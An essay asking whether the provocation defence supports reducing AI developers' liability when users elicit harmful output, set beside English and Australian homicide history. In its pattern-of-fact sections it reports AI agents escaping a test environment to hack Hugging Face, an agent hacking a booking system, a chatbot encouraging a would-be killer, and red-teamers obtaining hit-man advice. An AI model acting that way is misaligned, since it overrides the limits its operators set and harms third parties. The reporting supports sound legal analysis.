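# The provocation defence as a model for developer liability when users elicit harmful AI output

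## The question and the people involved

The provocation defence is a partial defence to murder. It reduces the offence to manslaughter when the killer was provoked into losing self-control. Courts applied it for centuries, but many legal systems, led by Australian states, have since abolished or narrowed it, partly because it let defendants blame the people they had killed. AI companies now make a similar argument, mostly in civil courts. They say that when a user manipulates a chatbot into producing something harmful, the user should be responsible for the result, and the company should be responsible for less of it or none. The question is whether the provocation defence supports that argument or whether its history counts against it.

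### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Google for defamation in Delaware in October 2025. He listed 22 statements about him that Google's AI products had generated since August, including claims that he had joined the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021 and had once shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says all the statements are invented, and Google does not contend that any of them is true. Google responded that Starbuck had purposely misused its tools to make them "hallucinate", the industry's term for presenting false statements as fact (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). Starbuck's lawyer called this response "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming".

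Google argues, then, that Starbuck himself caused the output he is complaining about. Starbuck says Google built the system and knew what it was doing. He had complained publicly to the company in December 2023 about an earlier chatbot, Bard, and had written to Google twice in the summer of 2025, the second time two days before the first statement on his list.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case before either side had to produce evidence. In July 2026 the judge, Meghan Adams, refused. At that stage a Delaware judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI, when questioned, generated an admission of "deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disagree with. Google wanted the judge to infer that manipulative inputs had produced the admission. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v.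 Google LLC*, declined because that would have meant drawing an inference in favour of the party seeking dismissal. She left the circumstances of the admission for discovery, when each side must hand over its evidence.

In this ruling, Adams did not find that Google defamed anyone or decide whether proving manipulation would help Google. Adams resolved the motion on ordinary defamation precedents and, as Claims Journal (2026) observed, put off the novel questions. Google had conceded, for this motion only, that a chatbot's output can be defamatory.

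Who typed the prompts is still unsettled, and it matters because defamation requires that someone other than the plaintiff received the statement. Adams inferred for now that other people had, but acknowledged that Starbuck may struggle to prove it. If Starbuck alone saw the 22 statements, his claim fails, and no court will need a theory of manipulation to reject it.

### Developers, deployers and users

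A developer is the company that trains an AI model and builds its safeguards, and a deployer is the company that offers the model to the public in a product. Google is both in Starbuck's case, but a bank that uses another company's model on its help page is only a deployer. The user is the person who types the prompts, and may or may not be the person harmed.

Real supply chains can be longer than this. A cloud provider may host the model and another firm may customise it, which makes it harder to decide which company should pay. It is harder still if the developer has released the model for anyone to download. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but would give hosts and deployers a share where their own choices contributed to the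 harm.

A safeguard is anything a developer or deployer puts in place to stop a model from producing harmful output. Developers build some safeguards in through training, by teaching the model to decline certain requests. Others are added around the model, either as separate programs that screen requests and answers or as a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that applies to every conversation. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) describes an AI system as working within nested instructions from two or more parties, where the developer sets the limits and the user sets the task.

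Under that arrangement, a model can still produce output it usually refuses to give. The model bases each answer on all the text it is given, including the user's, and training can make a refusal very likely but not certain. Developers cannot test every possible phrasing before release, so a request that fails in one wording may succeed in another. Adversarial prompting means wording requests to get output that the developer's safeguards are meant to prevent.

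The definition depends on the user's purpose. Someone who asks a plain question and gets a dangerous answer has not prompted adversarially, even if a determined manipulator would have extracted the same answer. Google's accusation against Starbuck is a borderline case because models also make things up without any encouragement. When Starbuck first sued, a Google spokesperson called hallucinations "a well-known issue for all LLMs" (large language models, the kind behind chatbots), according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. The better known this fault is, the weaker any one hallucination is as evidence that the user forced it.

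### Guilt, liability and penalties

The same output can lead to a criminal prosecution, a private lawsuit or a regulator's fine. Mitigation, which reduces responsibility without removing it, works differently in each.

In a criminal case the state prosecutes and must usually prove a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. Krook points out that the law does not treat an AI system as a legal person or as having a guilty mind, so prosecutors must find a person or a company to charge. He discusses the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill young man who told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot's replies were encouraging, and police later found him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence and arrested him. The sentencing judge found that the encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not dwell on the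 liability of the company behind the app. Mitigation means that a person is convicted of a lesser offence or given a lighter sentence, and the provocation defence in its classic form led to conviction for a lesser offence.

Civil liability is what one party owes another, and the injured person enforces it by suing, usually for money and sometimes for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects the common law of torts, the judge-made law of civil wrongs, to govern frontier AI development largely by itself until legislatures regulate more firmly. The most general tort claim is negligence, for which the claimant must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the alternative, the company must pay even if it took reasonable care. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University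 of Washington, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law.

Mitigation in a civil case means smaller damages. The usual device is comparative fault, a rule that cuts an injured person's damages by their own share of the blame. (Lawyers also speak of a claimant's duty to "mitigate" a loss by not letting it grow. That is a separate idea.)

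Regulatory penalties enforce public rules, and an authority can often seek one without showing that any particular person suffered a loss. Mitigation of such a penalty means a lower fine. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, regulators can fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging a public nuisance and misleading statements about how the company tests its models. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state wants an injunction and fines of $2,500 per violation, among other remedies. Bonta is suing in a civil court, so the distinction between civil liability and a regulatory penalty depends more on the purpose of the payment than on the type of court.

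An argument for leniency that is persuasive in a criminal court may be a poor one in a civil court, where leniency can be at the claimant's expense. When a judge shortens a prison sentence, nobody else has to serve the rest, and a lower fine reduces only public revenue. But when a court halves the damages that a company owes, the injured person goes without the other half unless someone else can pay it.

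### Four patterns of fact

In the first pattern, a user harms a third person. A woman suing OpenAI alleges that a man used ChatGPT to generate defamatory, clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her family and colleagues. According to the complaint, which the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes at length, she gave OpenAI the man's name, described what he was doing and asked it to intervene, but it chose not to. Another woman is suing over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This pattern also includes the cases over sexualised images of real people that users obtained from the chatbot Grok. None of these claimants prompted the model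 or had any part in what the user did to it.

In other cases the user is the person harmed. The best-known example is *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which parents blame ChatGPT for their teenage son's suicide. Starbuck's case also fits here if Google is right that he wrote the prompts himself, but it belongs to the first pattern if other people asked about him and believed what they read. Cases in which the user is harmed are the closest to the old homicide trials, because the company is accusing the injured person.

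A third group of users are testers and investigators who harm nobody. Developers employ people to find weak points in their models by attacking them, a practice called red-teaming, and outsiders do it too. Noema's *When The AI Says To Kill* reports that ChatGPT gave the writer practical advice in April on a question about hiring a hit man, but refused every version of the question in July. The writer's purpose had not changed, so the likelier explanation is a change in the safeguards. Such an exchange gives nobody a claim for damages, but it may be good evidence of what the developer could have foreseen when a later user asks the same thing in earnest.

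In the last pattern, an AI system does harm that no user asked for or manipulated it into doing. This happens mainly with agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. In Krook's example, an agent names the best train from Paris to London and then books the ticket. In September 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI because agents the company was testing had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants an injunction but no damages, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

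OpenAI itself attributed the attack to two of its most capable models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). The problem does not seem to be confined to OpenAI. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports of thousands of incidents in which models acted without human intervention.

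Since January 2026, California's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a case on the ground that the system "autonomously caused the harm". A company with no user to blame therefore can't blame the machine instead in California. The words Bot Mutiny quotes from the section concern the machine's autonomy. Google's complaint about Starbuck is that a human interfered with the machine, which is a different defence.

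Some cases don't fit any one pattern. Axios mentions an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class. The man wanted a place, but there is no sign that he wanted the agent to hack anything or that he tried to get around any safeguard.

### The argument from provocation

No published work that sets adversarial prompting directly beside the provocation defence has come to light. The nearest is by Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2024), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, who ask whether the harmful outputs that red-teamers elicit create any real liability for a model's creators and deployers under American law. What follows is therefore a reconstruction, and not a quotation from any company's brief:

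1. Provocation lessens the blame of the person who was provoked.
2. Adversarial prompting is a kind of provocation.
3. What lessens a person's blame should lessen a company's.
4. So adversarial prompting should reduce developer liability.

Each step has a difficulty that is easy to miss. The first relies on a defence that many legislatures have abolished, so anyone who borrows it has to explain why its reasoning should apply in a new setting.

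The provocation defence is difficult to apply to developers because the person provoked and the defendant are no longer the same. In a homicide trial, the defendant who pleads provocation is the person who was provoked. When a user manipulates a chatbot, the user's words act on the model, but the defendant is a company whose staff may never see the conversation. Even if a model could be provoked, it would not follow that anyone had provoked the company.

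The third step moves from blame to liability as if they were the same. Under strict liability, a company can owe damages without being to blame. In negligence, the court looks at the precautions the company took, many of them months before the user used the system, and the user's later conduct cannot make those precautions better.

The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that responsibility is a fixed quantity, so that any responsibility the user takes on reduces the developer's. Krook would instead hold both responsible, by creating offences for users who knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails and making developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. In the autumn of 2026, several US senators from both parties similarly pressed for civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models, as Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI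 Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports. If they are right, a court could find that a user behaved very badly and still have no reason to reduce the developer's liability.

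## How the provocation defence worked

The idea that provocation lessens the blame of the person provoked comes from English homicide law, where judges first accepted it to spare some killers from execution. From the thirteenth century, the penalty for every felonious killing was death. A justifiable killing led to an acquittal, and an excusable one led almost automatically to a royal pardon. A man who killed in a rage after serious provocation did not clearly fit either category.

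*Partial Defences to Murder* (2003), a consultation paper by the Law Commission for England and Wales, dates the foundations of the modern defence to the seventeenth century. Murder then required "malice aforethought", which meant premeditation, so killing in sudden anger was manslaughter, for which the killer did not hang. A man named Manning caught another man having sex with his wife and killed him by throwing a stool. He was branded, as was usual for manslaughter, and released. According to Legal History Miscellany's *Did England ever have a "tradition" allowing lighter punishments for men who killed unfaithful wives?* (2016), the court told the man with the iron to "burn him gently", because there could be no greater provocation.

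Ideas about honour played a part too. Jeremy Horder, whose *Provocation and Responsibility* (1992) is the Law Commission's main guide to this period, explains that contemporaries thought it virtuous for a man of honour to answer certain insults with controlled violence. If he went somewhat too far, they put it down to human frailty. Lord Hoffmann wrote in *Regina v Smith (Morgan James)* (2000) that anger in hot blood for a proper reason had been "the badge of a man of honour". Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, remarked in 1949 that men had also carried swords as routinely as their descendants carried walking sticks. A quarrel could therefore easily turn fatal.

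Malice aforethought later lost its original meaning, and since the late nineteenth century it has meant an intention to kill or cause serious injury. A person can form that intention in a second, and most people who kill in anger have it. The defence therefore came to apply to killers whose conduct met every element of murder, since a killer without that intention did not need the defence. Some judges still use the older theory. Plater, Line and Fitz-Gibbon report in *The Provoking Operation of Provocation* (2017) that Australia's High Court held in 2015 that provocation denies the malice implicit in an intention to kill.

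### From fixed categories to the reasonable man

Early judges decided for themselves which affronts were serious enough. The standard list of these affronts comes from *R v Mawgridge* (1707). John Mawgridge had been threatening a woman in company, and a Mr Cope asked him to stop. Mawgridge demanded a fight. Cope put him off until another time and asked him to be civil or leave. Mawgridge got up to go, then snatched a full bottle of wine and threw it at Cope's head. Cope threw a bottle back, and Mawgridge stabbed him with his sword.

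Chief Justice Holt held that this was murder, then listed four situations in which a killing would be only manslaughter. The victim might have assaulted the killer by pulling his nose or flicking his forehead, or might have been fighting the killer's friend. The killer might have been rescuing a stranger held by force, or might have caught the victim in adultery with his wife, which Holt called "the highest invasion of property". Insulting words were not on the list. If a man answered them with a box on the ear that happened to kill the speaker, that could also be manslaughter, but only because so light a blow showed no intention to do serious harm.

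During the nineteenth century judges replaced the list with a general standard. At first they mostly asked whether the killer had acted from passion or by design. In *Lynch* (1832) a man whose friend had punched him outside a pub went away, came back moments later with a knife and killed him. Lynch's father testified that his son always carried the knife, which helped the defence because fetching one specially would have suggested a plan. The judge also let the jury consider that Lynch was "of no very strong intellect" and might need longer than most people to calm down. The jury convicted him of manslaughter.

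Such allowances became rarer. In *Rex v Kirkham* (1837) Mr Justice Coleridge accepted that the law makes concessions to human frailty, but said that it "will not indulge human ferocity" and requires reasonable control over the passions. Mr Justice Keating turned this into a test in *Welsh* (1869). The provocation had to be serious enough that it might naturally cause an ordinary, reasonable man to lose his self-control and do what the accused did. Courts applied the test strictly for almost ninety years. In *Bedder* (1954) an impotent man had killed a prostitute who taunted him about his impotence. The House of Lords held that the jury had to ignore the impotence, because the reasonable man was not impotent.

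Courts often applied the test leniently. The Royal Commission on Capital Punishment (1949 to 1953) found that judges softened the rules when they explained them to juries, and that juries returned manslaughter verdicts the evidence could hardly support. Home Secretaries recommended mercy for some of those convicted of murder.

Lawyers usually took their definition of provocation from *R v Duffy* (1949). Mr Justice Devlin told the jury that provocation was something "done by the dead man to the accused". It had to be serious enough to make any reasonable person lose control, and the accused must actually have suffered "a sudden and temporary loss of self-control". He added that a desire for revenge was inconsistent with provocation, because anyone who has consciously formed one has had time to think.

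Section 3 of the Homicide Act 1957 changed the test for provocation. Juries could now consider things said as well as things done. Once there was evidence that provocation had made the accused lose self-control, the judge had to let the jury decide whether it was "enough to make a reasonable man do as he did". Previously, judges could keep weak claims from the jury. Courts also came to read "provoked" as simply "caused", which let in conduct that was not wrongful. In later cases they accepted that a baby's crying or an official's enforcement of a planning order could count.

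*Bedder* was hard to reconcile with the new section, since many taunts hurt only because of who hears them. The House of Lords abandoned it in *DPP v Camplin* (1978). Camplin, who was fifteen, killed a man with a chapati pan after the man raped him and laughed at him. Lord Diplock held that the jury should compare Camplin with a person of his age and sex who had ordinary powers of self-control and shared his other characteristics so far as they affected the gravity of the provocation. A disability could therefore make an insult worse, but a violent temper could not lower the standard of self-control. Diplock conceded that his allowance for age was not strictly logical, but he thought it uncompassionate to demand "old heads upon young shoulders".

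In *Smith* (2000), the House of Lords went further and allowed juries to consider characteristics that weakened the accused's self-control, such as depression. Parliament replaced the defence in 2009.

### The elements applied to one killing

Suppose that Hale, who has a stammer, is drinking in an English pub in 1980. Another customer, Pryce, has mocked the stammer for months. Tonight Pryce knocks the glass out of Hale's hand and mimics him in front of the whole room. Hale grabs the stool beside him and swings it at Pryce's head, intending to seriously injure him, and Pryce dies. Because Hale intended to seriously injure Pryce, he is guilty of murder unless he has a defence, and the only sentence for murder is life imprisonment.

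The jury would begin with the provoking conduct. In 1980 it could consider both the blow to the glass and the mimicry. A generation earlier, Hale's lawyer would have had to rely mainly on the blow, and the judge might have thought it too slight to leave to a jury.

Hale must also have actually lost his self-control, though he need not have been in a frenzy or unaware of what he was doing. In *Phillips v The Queen* (1969) Lord Diplock rejected the idea that there is nothing between "icy detachment and going berserk". But if witnesses describe Hale smiling, finishing his conversation and choosing the heaviest stool, his defence will probably fail, however badly Pryce behaved. Once there is some evidence that Hale lost control, the prosecution must disprove provocation.

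The defence also depended on how quickly the defendant acted. Hale struck at once, with something already within reach. If he had walked home for a chisel and returned two hours later, he would have seemed to be taking revenge, and a court in 1913 held that two hours was too long. The defendants in *Ibrams*, in the early 1980s, had suffered gross bullying, but they lost the defence because they carried out a planned attack five nights after the last incident. The Court of Appeal relaxed this slightly in *Ahluwalia* (1992), treating a delay as evidence against a sudden loss of self-control rather than as an automatic bar.

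Finally, the jury must ask whether an ordinary person might have done the same. After *Camplin*, the ordinary person is a man of Hale's age with ordinary self-control, who also has a stammer and has put up with months of mockery about it. If Hale is notorious for starting fights, the jury must disregard his temper. It must also consider what Hale did, not just whether an ordinary person would have been angry. In *McCarthy* (1954), Lord Goddard thought that a sexual proposition might have provoked a blow, "perhaps more than one", but could not excuse beating a man's head against the road.

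If the jury decides that an ordinary man might have swung the stool, Hale is guilty of manslaughter and the judge can choose the sentence. The Law Commission estimated in 2003 that the longest fixed term likely in such a case was about seven years, and that many offenders given that term would serve five years or less. A person convicted of murder would probably serve more than twice as long.

Hale would have had no provocation defence if Pryce had survived. Provocation was a defence only to murder, so on a charge of wounding, or even attempted murder, it could only shorten the sentence. In 1980 the Criminal Law Revision Committee, an official advisory body, pointed out the odd result that a husband who stabbed his wife and her lover, killing only the lover, could be guilty of the manslaughter of the lover and the attempted murder of his wife.

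### Limits on the defence

For about 250 years, words alone were almost never enough to establish provocation. A judge suggested in 1871 that a wife's sudden confession of adultery might be an exception. In *Holmes v DPP* (1946), the House of Lords held that even such a confession was not enough, "save in circumstances of the most extreme and exceptional character". Viscount Simon reasoned that wives could now divorce unfaithful husbands on the same terms as husbands could divorce wives, so neither could answer an admission with fatal violence and then plead provocation. He added that Othello would have been guilty of murder even if Iago had been telling the truth. Section 3 of the Homicide Act 1957 abolished the rule.

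Before 1957 the provoking conduct also had to be wrongful. A draft criminal code of 1879 provided that nobody gives provocation "by doing that which he had a legal right to do". The Law Commission explains that if the defence exists partly because the victim shared responsibility for what happened, it makes no sense to use it against a victim who was entitled to act as he did. Few English lawyers before 1957 would have accepted a baby's crying as provocation.

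A killer who had invited the provocation also had a weak defence. Mawgridge could not rely on Cope's throwing a bottle as provocation, because he had thrown one first. *Rex v Kirkham* covers a related situation, in which one man decides to kill another before they meet, quarrel and exchange blows. The killing is murder if it results from the earlier decision and not from the quarrel.

These are fairly easy cases, because the provocation did not really cause the killing. A harder case is someone who merely exposes himself to provocation, such as a blackmailer who kills when his victim turns on him. A bystander who stands up for the target of racist abuse in a hostile crowd also risks provocation, and few people would hold that against him. The Law Commission's final report after the consultation, *Partial Defences to Murder* (2004), recommended excluding the defence only where the accused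 had incited the provocation as an excuse for violence. It left the blackmailer's case to the jury's common sense, because the Commission had found no workable rule to separate him from the bystander.

Courts and legislatures disagreed about when a killer could rely on a wrong the dead person had done to somebody else. Holt allowed this when the person wronged was a friend, or a stranger held by force. Another old case extended the defence to a father who ran three quarters of a mile to hit the boy who had bloodied his son's nose. But Devlin's definition in *Duffy* required an act done "to the accused". Western Australia's criminal code limited the defence to wrongs against the accused, people in his immediate care, close family, and his master or servant. English courts were more generous after 1957. In *Pearson* (1992), two brothers had killed their violent father, and the Court of Appeal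 held that one brother could rely on what the father had done to the other.

The case is more difficult when the provocation came from someone other than the person killed. *Duffy* ruled this out by referring to acts of "the dead man". Section 3 had no such requirement, and in *Davies* (1975) the Court of Appeal accepted provocation by a third party. The Law Commission thought in 2004 that such a defence should nearly always fail the ordinary-person test, since nobody of ordinary restraint deliberately attacks one person because another provoked them. It wanted to keep the defence available for accidents and mistakes, as when a man swings at the person provoking him and kills a bystander.

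### Partial justification or partial excuse

Lawyers have never agreed on why provocation should reduce murder to manslaughter. The defendant may be offering a justification, claiming that the killing was at least partly right, or an excuse, admitting that it was wrong but asking for less blame. In his 1956 lecture *A Plea for Excuses*, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin used provocation as an example of a plea that might be either. The defendant may mean that passion had taken over, so that he was not entirely acting of his own accord, or that the other person had injured him so badly that he was entitled to retaliate. Austin did not try to settle the ambiguity.

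If provocation is a partial justification, the victim's conduct matters most. The criminal law scholar Andrew Ashworth argued in 1976 that an unlawful act by the victim was the common feature of Holt's four categories. This explains why the old law protected people who were exercising their rights, and why Mawgridge lost. It explains less well why those particular wrongs were included. Horder objects that Ashworth does not account for how grave each wrong seemed to people at the time. Pulling a man's nose is a minor assault, and it became a reason to kill only among people who cared a great deal about honour.

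The more basic objection to treating provocation as a partial justification is that an insult or an affair does not make killing even partly right, because people who behave badly keep their full right to life. The Law Commission noted in 2003 that many people today would reject the idea of partial justification, and later critics complained mainly that the defence blamed victims. A defender can reply that the killer had some right to be angry, but that does not show that the killing was partly justified.

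Joshua Dressler, an American criminal law scholar, defended the excuse theory in *Provocation: Partial Justification or Partial Excuse?* (1988). On this view, the killing was simply wrong, but anger had weakened the killer's self-control, and the law should show some mercy because ordinary people share that weakness. Nineteenth-century judgments that refer to human frailty fit this view well, as does Devlin's emphasis on loss of self-control. According to Plater and colleagues, excuse had largely replaced justification as the defence's rationale by the twentieth century.

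A pure excuse would cover far too many people. When counsel argued in *Lesbini* (1914) that the court should consider the accused's own temperament, Mr Justice Avory answered that a bad-tempered man would then be guilty of manslaughter where a good-tempered man would be guilty of murder. The ordinary-person test prevents that result, but the excuse theory does not easily explain the test. If Hale could not control himself, it hardly matters that someone else in his place could have. The theory also gives no obvious reason to require that a human being did the provoking. The Law Commission observed that a barking dog or a late bus can be as irritating as a crying baby.

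It is also doubtful whether killers lose control in the way the theory supposes. Psychiatrists told the Law Commission that people who "lose" their self-control and kill generally do so when it puts them at little risk. A strong man may lose control with someone smaller, but an angry person is much less likely to attack someone who would probably win the fight. This evidence is modest because it came from discussions rather than a study. Still, it suggests that many of these killers had self-control and failed to use it, which is a much weaker excuse than having none.

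In 1997 Victoria Nourse, an American law professor, proposed a way of combining the two theories. She pointed out that an emotion can be justified when the act it leads to is not. When someone is angry, we expect the reason to be a wrong that somebody has done. A man who kills his wife's rapist and a man who kills his wife because she is leaving him may be equally upset, but only the first has a reason for outrage that the law itself recognises, since it punishes rape. Nourse called provocation a "warranted excuse" because the justified anger partly excuses the unjustified killing.

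The Law Commission took a similar view in 2004, when it recommended keeping a reformed defence for people whose victims had given them "a justifiable sense of being seriously wronged". It illustrated the limit with an example of Horder's, in which a white racist flies into a rage and kills a black man for speaking to him first. The killer should have no defence, even though his fury may be overwhelming, because nobody has wronged him. Hale would probably still have a case, because months of public mockery are a real wrong, but he would not have one if he had been provoked by a crying baby.

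This seems the best of the three accounts, although it does not explain why justified anger should count in favour of someone who goes on to kill. The Commission answered that killing in anger at a serious wrong is less wicked than killing out of greed or jealousy. Many people would agree but still think the difference should be recognised in sentencing. When the Commission asked for views on the moral basis of the defence, the replies divided fairly evenly between justification, excuse and having no defence. But most of those who wanted no defence also wanted to end the mandatory life sentence, so that judges could take provocation into account after a murder conviction.

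## Why critics said the defence blamed victims

While lawyers argued about whether provocation justified or excused a killing, the public argument in Australia was about particular verdicts and whether the defence blamed victims for their own deaths. A parliamentary committee in New South Wales reviewed the defence in 2012 and 2013 and identified four main concerns. *Provocation, NSW Style* (Crofts and Loughnan, 2014) lists them as gender bias, archaism, a culture of victim blaming and the difficulty juries had in understanding the defence.

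"Victim blaming" covers several complaints, some better founded than others. Critics said that a killer could accuse a victim who was dead and could not reply, and that the law treated leaving a partner, infidelity or a sexual advance as partly deserving violence. They also said that the defence worked better for men who killed in anger than for women who killed in fear, and that it excused people for losing their temper when they could have controlled it. Much of the force of these complaints came from three trials.

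### Green, Ramage and Singh

In 1993 Malcolm Green, who was 22, spent an evening drinking with an older friend, Donald Gillies, at Gillies's home in rural New South Wales, and stayed the night. According to Green, Gillies got into bed with him, touched him sexually and carried on after Green pushed him away. Green punched him many times and stabbed him repeatedly with scissors. He later said he had been thinking of his father, who he believed had sexually abused his sisters. His lawyers argued that this history made the advance far more upsetting to him than it would have been to most people, and that he lost control. The trial judge told the jury that the family history was irrelevant to provocation, and the jury convicted Green of murder.

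In *Green v The Queen* (1997) the High Court of Australia decided by three to two that the judge had been wrong, and ordered a retrial. The second jury convicted Green of manslaughter, and he received a sentence of ten and a half years. As Crofts and Loughnan explain, the majority declined to rule out the possibility that a non-violent homosexual advance could amount to provocation, but left the jury to decide whether an ordinary person could have lost control. Justice McHugh, in the majority, thought the touching mattered because it was sexual, given what Green believed about his father, and not because another man had done it. Justice Kirby, dissenting, said the defence would reach much too far if every woman who received a persistent but non-violent advance could kill the man and plead provocation.

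Julie Ramage left her husband James in 2003, after 22 years of marriage. About a month later he lured her to the family home in Melbourne, after making sure nobody else would be there. He beat her unconscious, strangled her and buried her in a shallow grave, the NZ Herald reported. He argued that she had provoked him by saying sex with him was repulsive and boasting about her new lover. The prosecution answered that she would never have taunted him, because he had been violent before and she was afraid of him, according to the journalist Karen Kissane. The jury acquitted him of murder but convicted him of manslaughter. Justice Osborn sentenced him to eleven years, with a minimum of eight.

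Chamanjot Singh killed his wife, Manpreet Kaur, at their home in western Sydney in December 2009 by cutting her throat eight times with a box cutter. The jury heard that he was jealous of the friends she had made in Australia and had beaten her several times, according to Deccan Herald's *Indian man found guilty manslaughter*. Singh pleaded guilty to manslaughter but not to murder. He said she had told him she loved another man and had threatened to get his permission to stay in Australia revoked. The news site Crikey reported that he had also overheard one of her relatives insulting his mother over the phone earlier that evening. In 2012 the jury accepted that the prosecution had not disproved provocation, and the judge sentenced him to eight years, with a minimum of six.

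### A conversation with one surviving witness

Ramage and Singh both relied mainly on things their wives had supposedly said, and neither wife was alive to give her own account. In New South Wales the prosecution had to disprove provocation beyond reasonable doubt. Even if Singh's jury was not sure he was telling the truth, it had to acquit him of murder if his account might reasonably be true and an ordinary person in his position could have lost control. Jaspreet Kaur (2012), the sister of Singh's wife, complained in *Inquiry into Partial Defence of Provocation* that the jury had accepted everything he said. Several jurors may have doubted him and still felt bound to acquit him of murder.

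Ramage's jury also heard little of the evidence that might have contradicted him. Jurors knew he was controlling, but not that he had head-butted Julie early in their marriage and broken her nose, or that she had often told people she feared he would kill her. Kissane reports that lawyers argued over such evidence in a hearing without the jury. Its absence seriously weakened the prosecution, which needed to show how frightened Julie was to answer the claim that she had taunted him. Her twin sister, Jane Ashton, was angry that the defence had dwelt on Julie's affairs while nobody could mention the broken nose (Kissane, in *I knew my sister had been killed, twin says*).

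This is partly a problem with homicide trials generally. A defendant who pleads self-defence also describes what the dead person did, and hardly anyone thinks self-defence should be abolished for that reason. A legislature could also let juries hear more about earlier violence without changing the law of provocation. But in self-defence cases the jury considers the danger the defendant thought he was in, whereas provocation makes the victim's insults and love affairs relevant even if she was no danger to anyone, because the jury has to decide how badly they would have hurt the defendant.

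The Queensland Law Reform Commission's *Just, clear and modern* (2025) accepted this complaint, finding that provocation defences can shift the focus of both the investigation and the trial towards the victim's behaviour. It recommended repealing the defences but requiring judges to consider provocation at sentencing. An accusation against the victim could then no longer change a murder verdict, but it could still be made in court, and the victim would be just as unable to answer it.

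### Causing a killing and being to blame for it

Julie Ramage's decision to leave was probably one of the causes of her death, since her husband would not have killed her that day if she had stayed with him. A prosecutor might say this to prove a motive without blaming her. Blaming her would mean thinking she did something wrong, and she was entitled to leave. Even if she did taunt him cruelly, it would not follow that he was less guilty of killing her. Similarly, when a company points to what a chatbot user typed, showing that the user helped cause the output does not show that the user is to blame for it.

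In principle, a defendant could plead provocation without blaming anyone, as the English cases about crying babies showed. A husband could say that his wife had done nothing wrong but that he had lost control.

The ordinary-person test made it difficult in practice to avoid blaming the victim. A jury could return a manslaughter verdict on this ground only if it thought the victim's conduct might have moved an ordinary person to act with the intention to kill or cause serious injury. When that conduct was a wife leaving home, the verdict implied that lethal violence was within the range of normal reactions. Ashton went further, saying that provocation assumes "a man has a right to punish his wife if she defies him", according to Echo Education's *Should the partial defence of provocation be available* (2005). This misstates the law, since Ramage went to prison for manslaughter and nobody in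 court suggested that he had such a right, but it is closer to the truth as history. Chief Justice Holt included a wife's adultery in his list because he thought it a grave wrong to the husband.

Some critics cared more about the name of the offence than the length of the sentence. Deakin University's *The injustice of the provocation defence in NSW continues* discusses a later New South Wales killing by a man named Hassan. It argues that a manslaughter conviction signals to the community that the victim's behaviour made the violence partly excusable. The author did not object to the length of Hassan's sentence, and on this view a long sentence for manslaughter would not change that signal.

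### What Queenslanders thought

The Queensland Law Reform Commission commissioned a survey to find out whether the public shared these objections. *Community attitudes to defences and sentences in cases of homicide and assault* (Boxall et al., 2024) reports online responses from 2,485 adults in the state. The researchers set quotas for age, sex, education, language and place of residence, and weighted the responses to match the population. Only 21.5% of invitations led to a completed survey, and some respondents came from a commercial panel, so this was not a random sample. The researchers also held 12 focus groups with 58 people.

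One of their scenarios closely resembles the Ramage case. Dylan accuses Vera, his long-term partner and the mother of his children, of having an affair, and then chokes her to death. Respondents read different versions of her reply. In one she admits the affair and says that her new partner is better at sex. In another she denies it but spits at him, and in the third she denies it and says she is leaving with the children. Overall, 83.6% thought Dylan should be guilty of murder and 15.1% chose manslaughter, the verdict that Ramage and Singh received.

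The gap is much too wide for an imperfect sample to explain. It undermines the idea that the defence reflected how most people judge a jealous killing, though it does not prove that the same people would have voted for murder as jurors. They read a short description in which the facts were certain, while the jurors in those trials had to allow for reasonable doubt. In the focus groups, where Vera made the sexual taunt, several participants were appalled that a person could plead words alone as a partial defence to murder.

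Vera's reply made some difference. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that 88.6% of respondents would choose murder if she said she was leaving, compared with 82.6% if she admitted the affair and taunted Dylan. Boxall and colleagues take this as evidence that people still give less protection to women who don't behave as women are expected to. Some respondents plainly blamed her, including one who wrote that "she egged him on". Others may only have thought that a cruel remark is harder to bear than the end of a relationship, without believing that Vera deserved any violence. We can't tell from the percentages how many people held each view.

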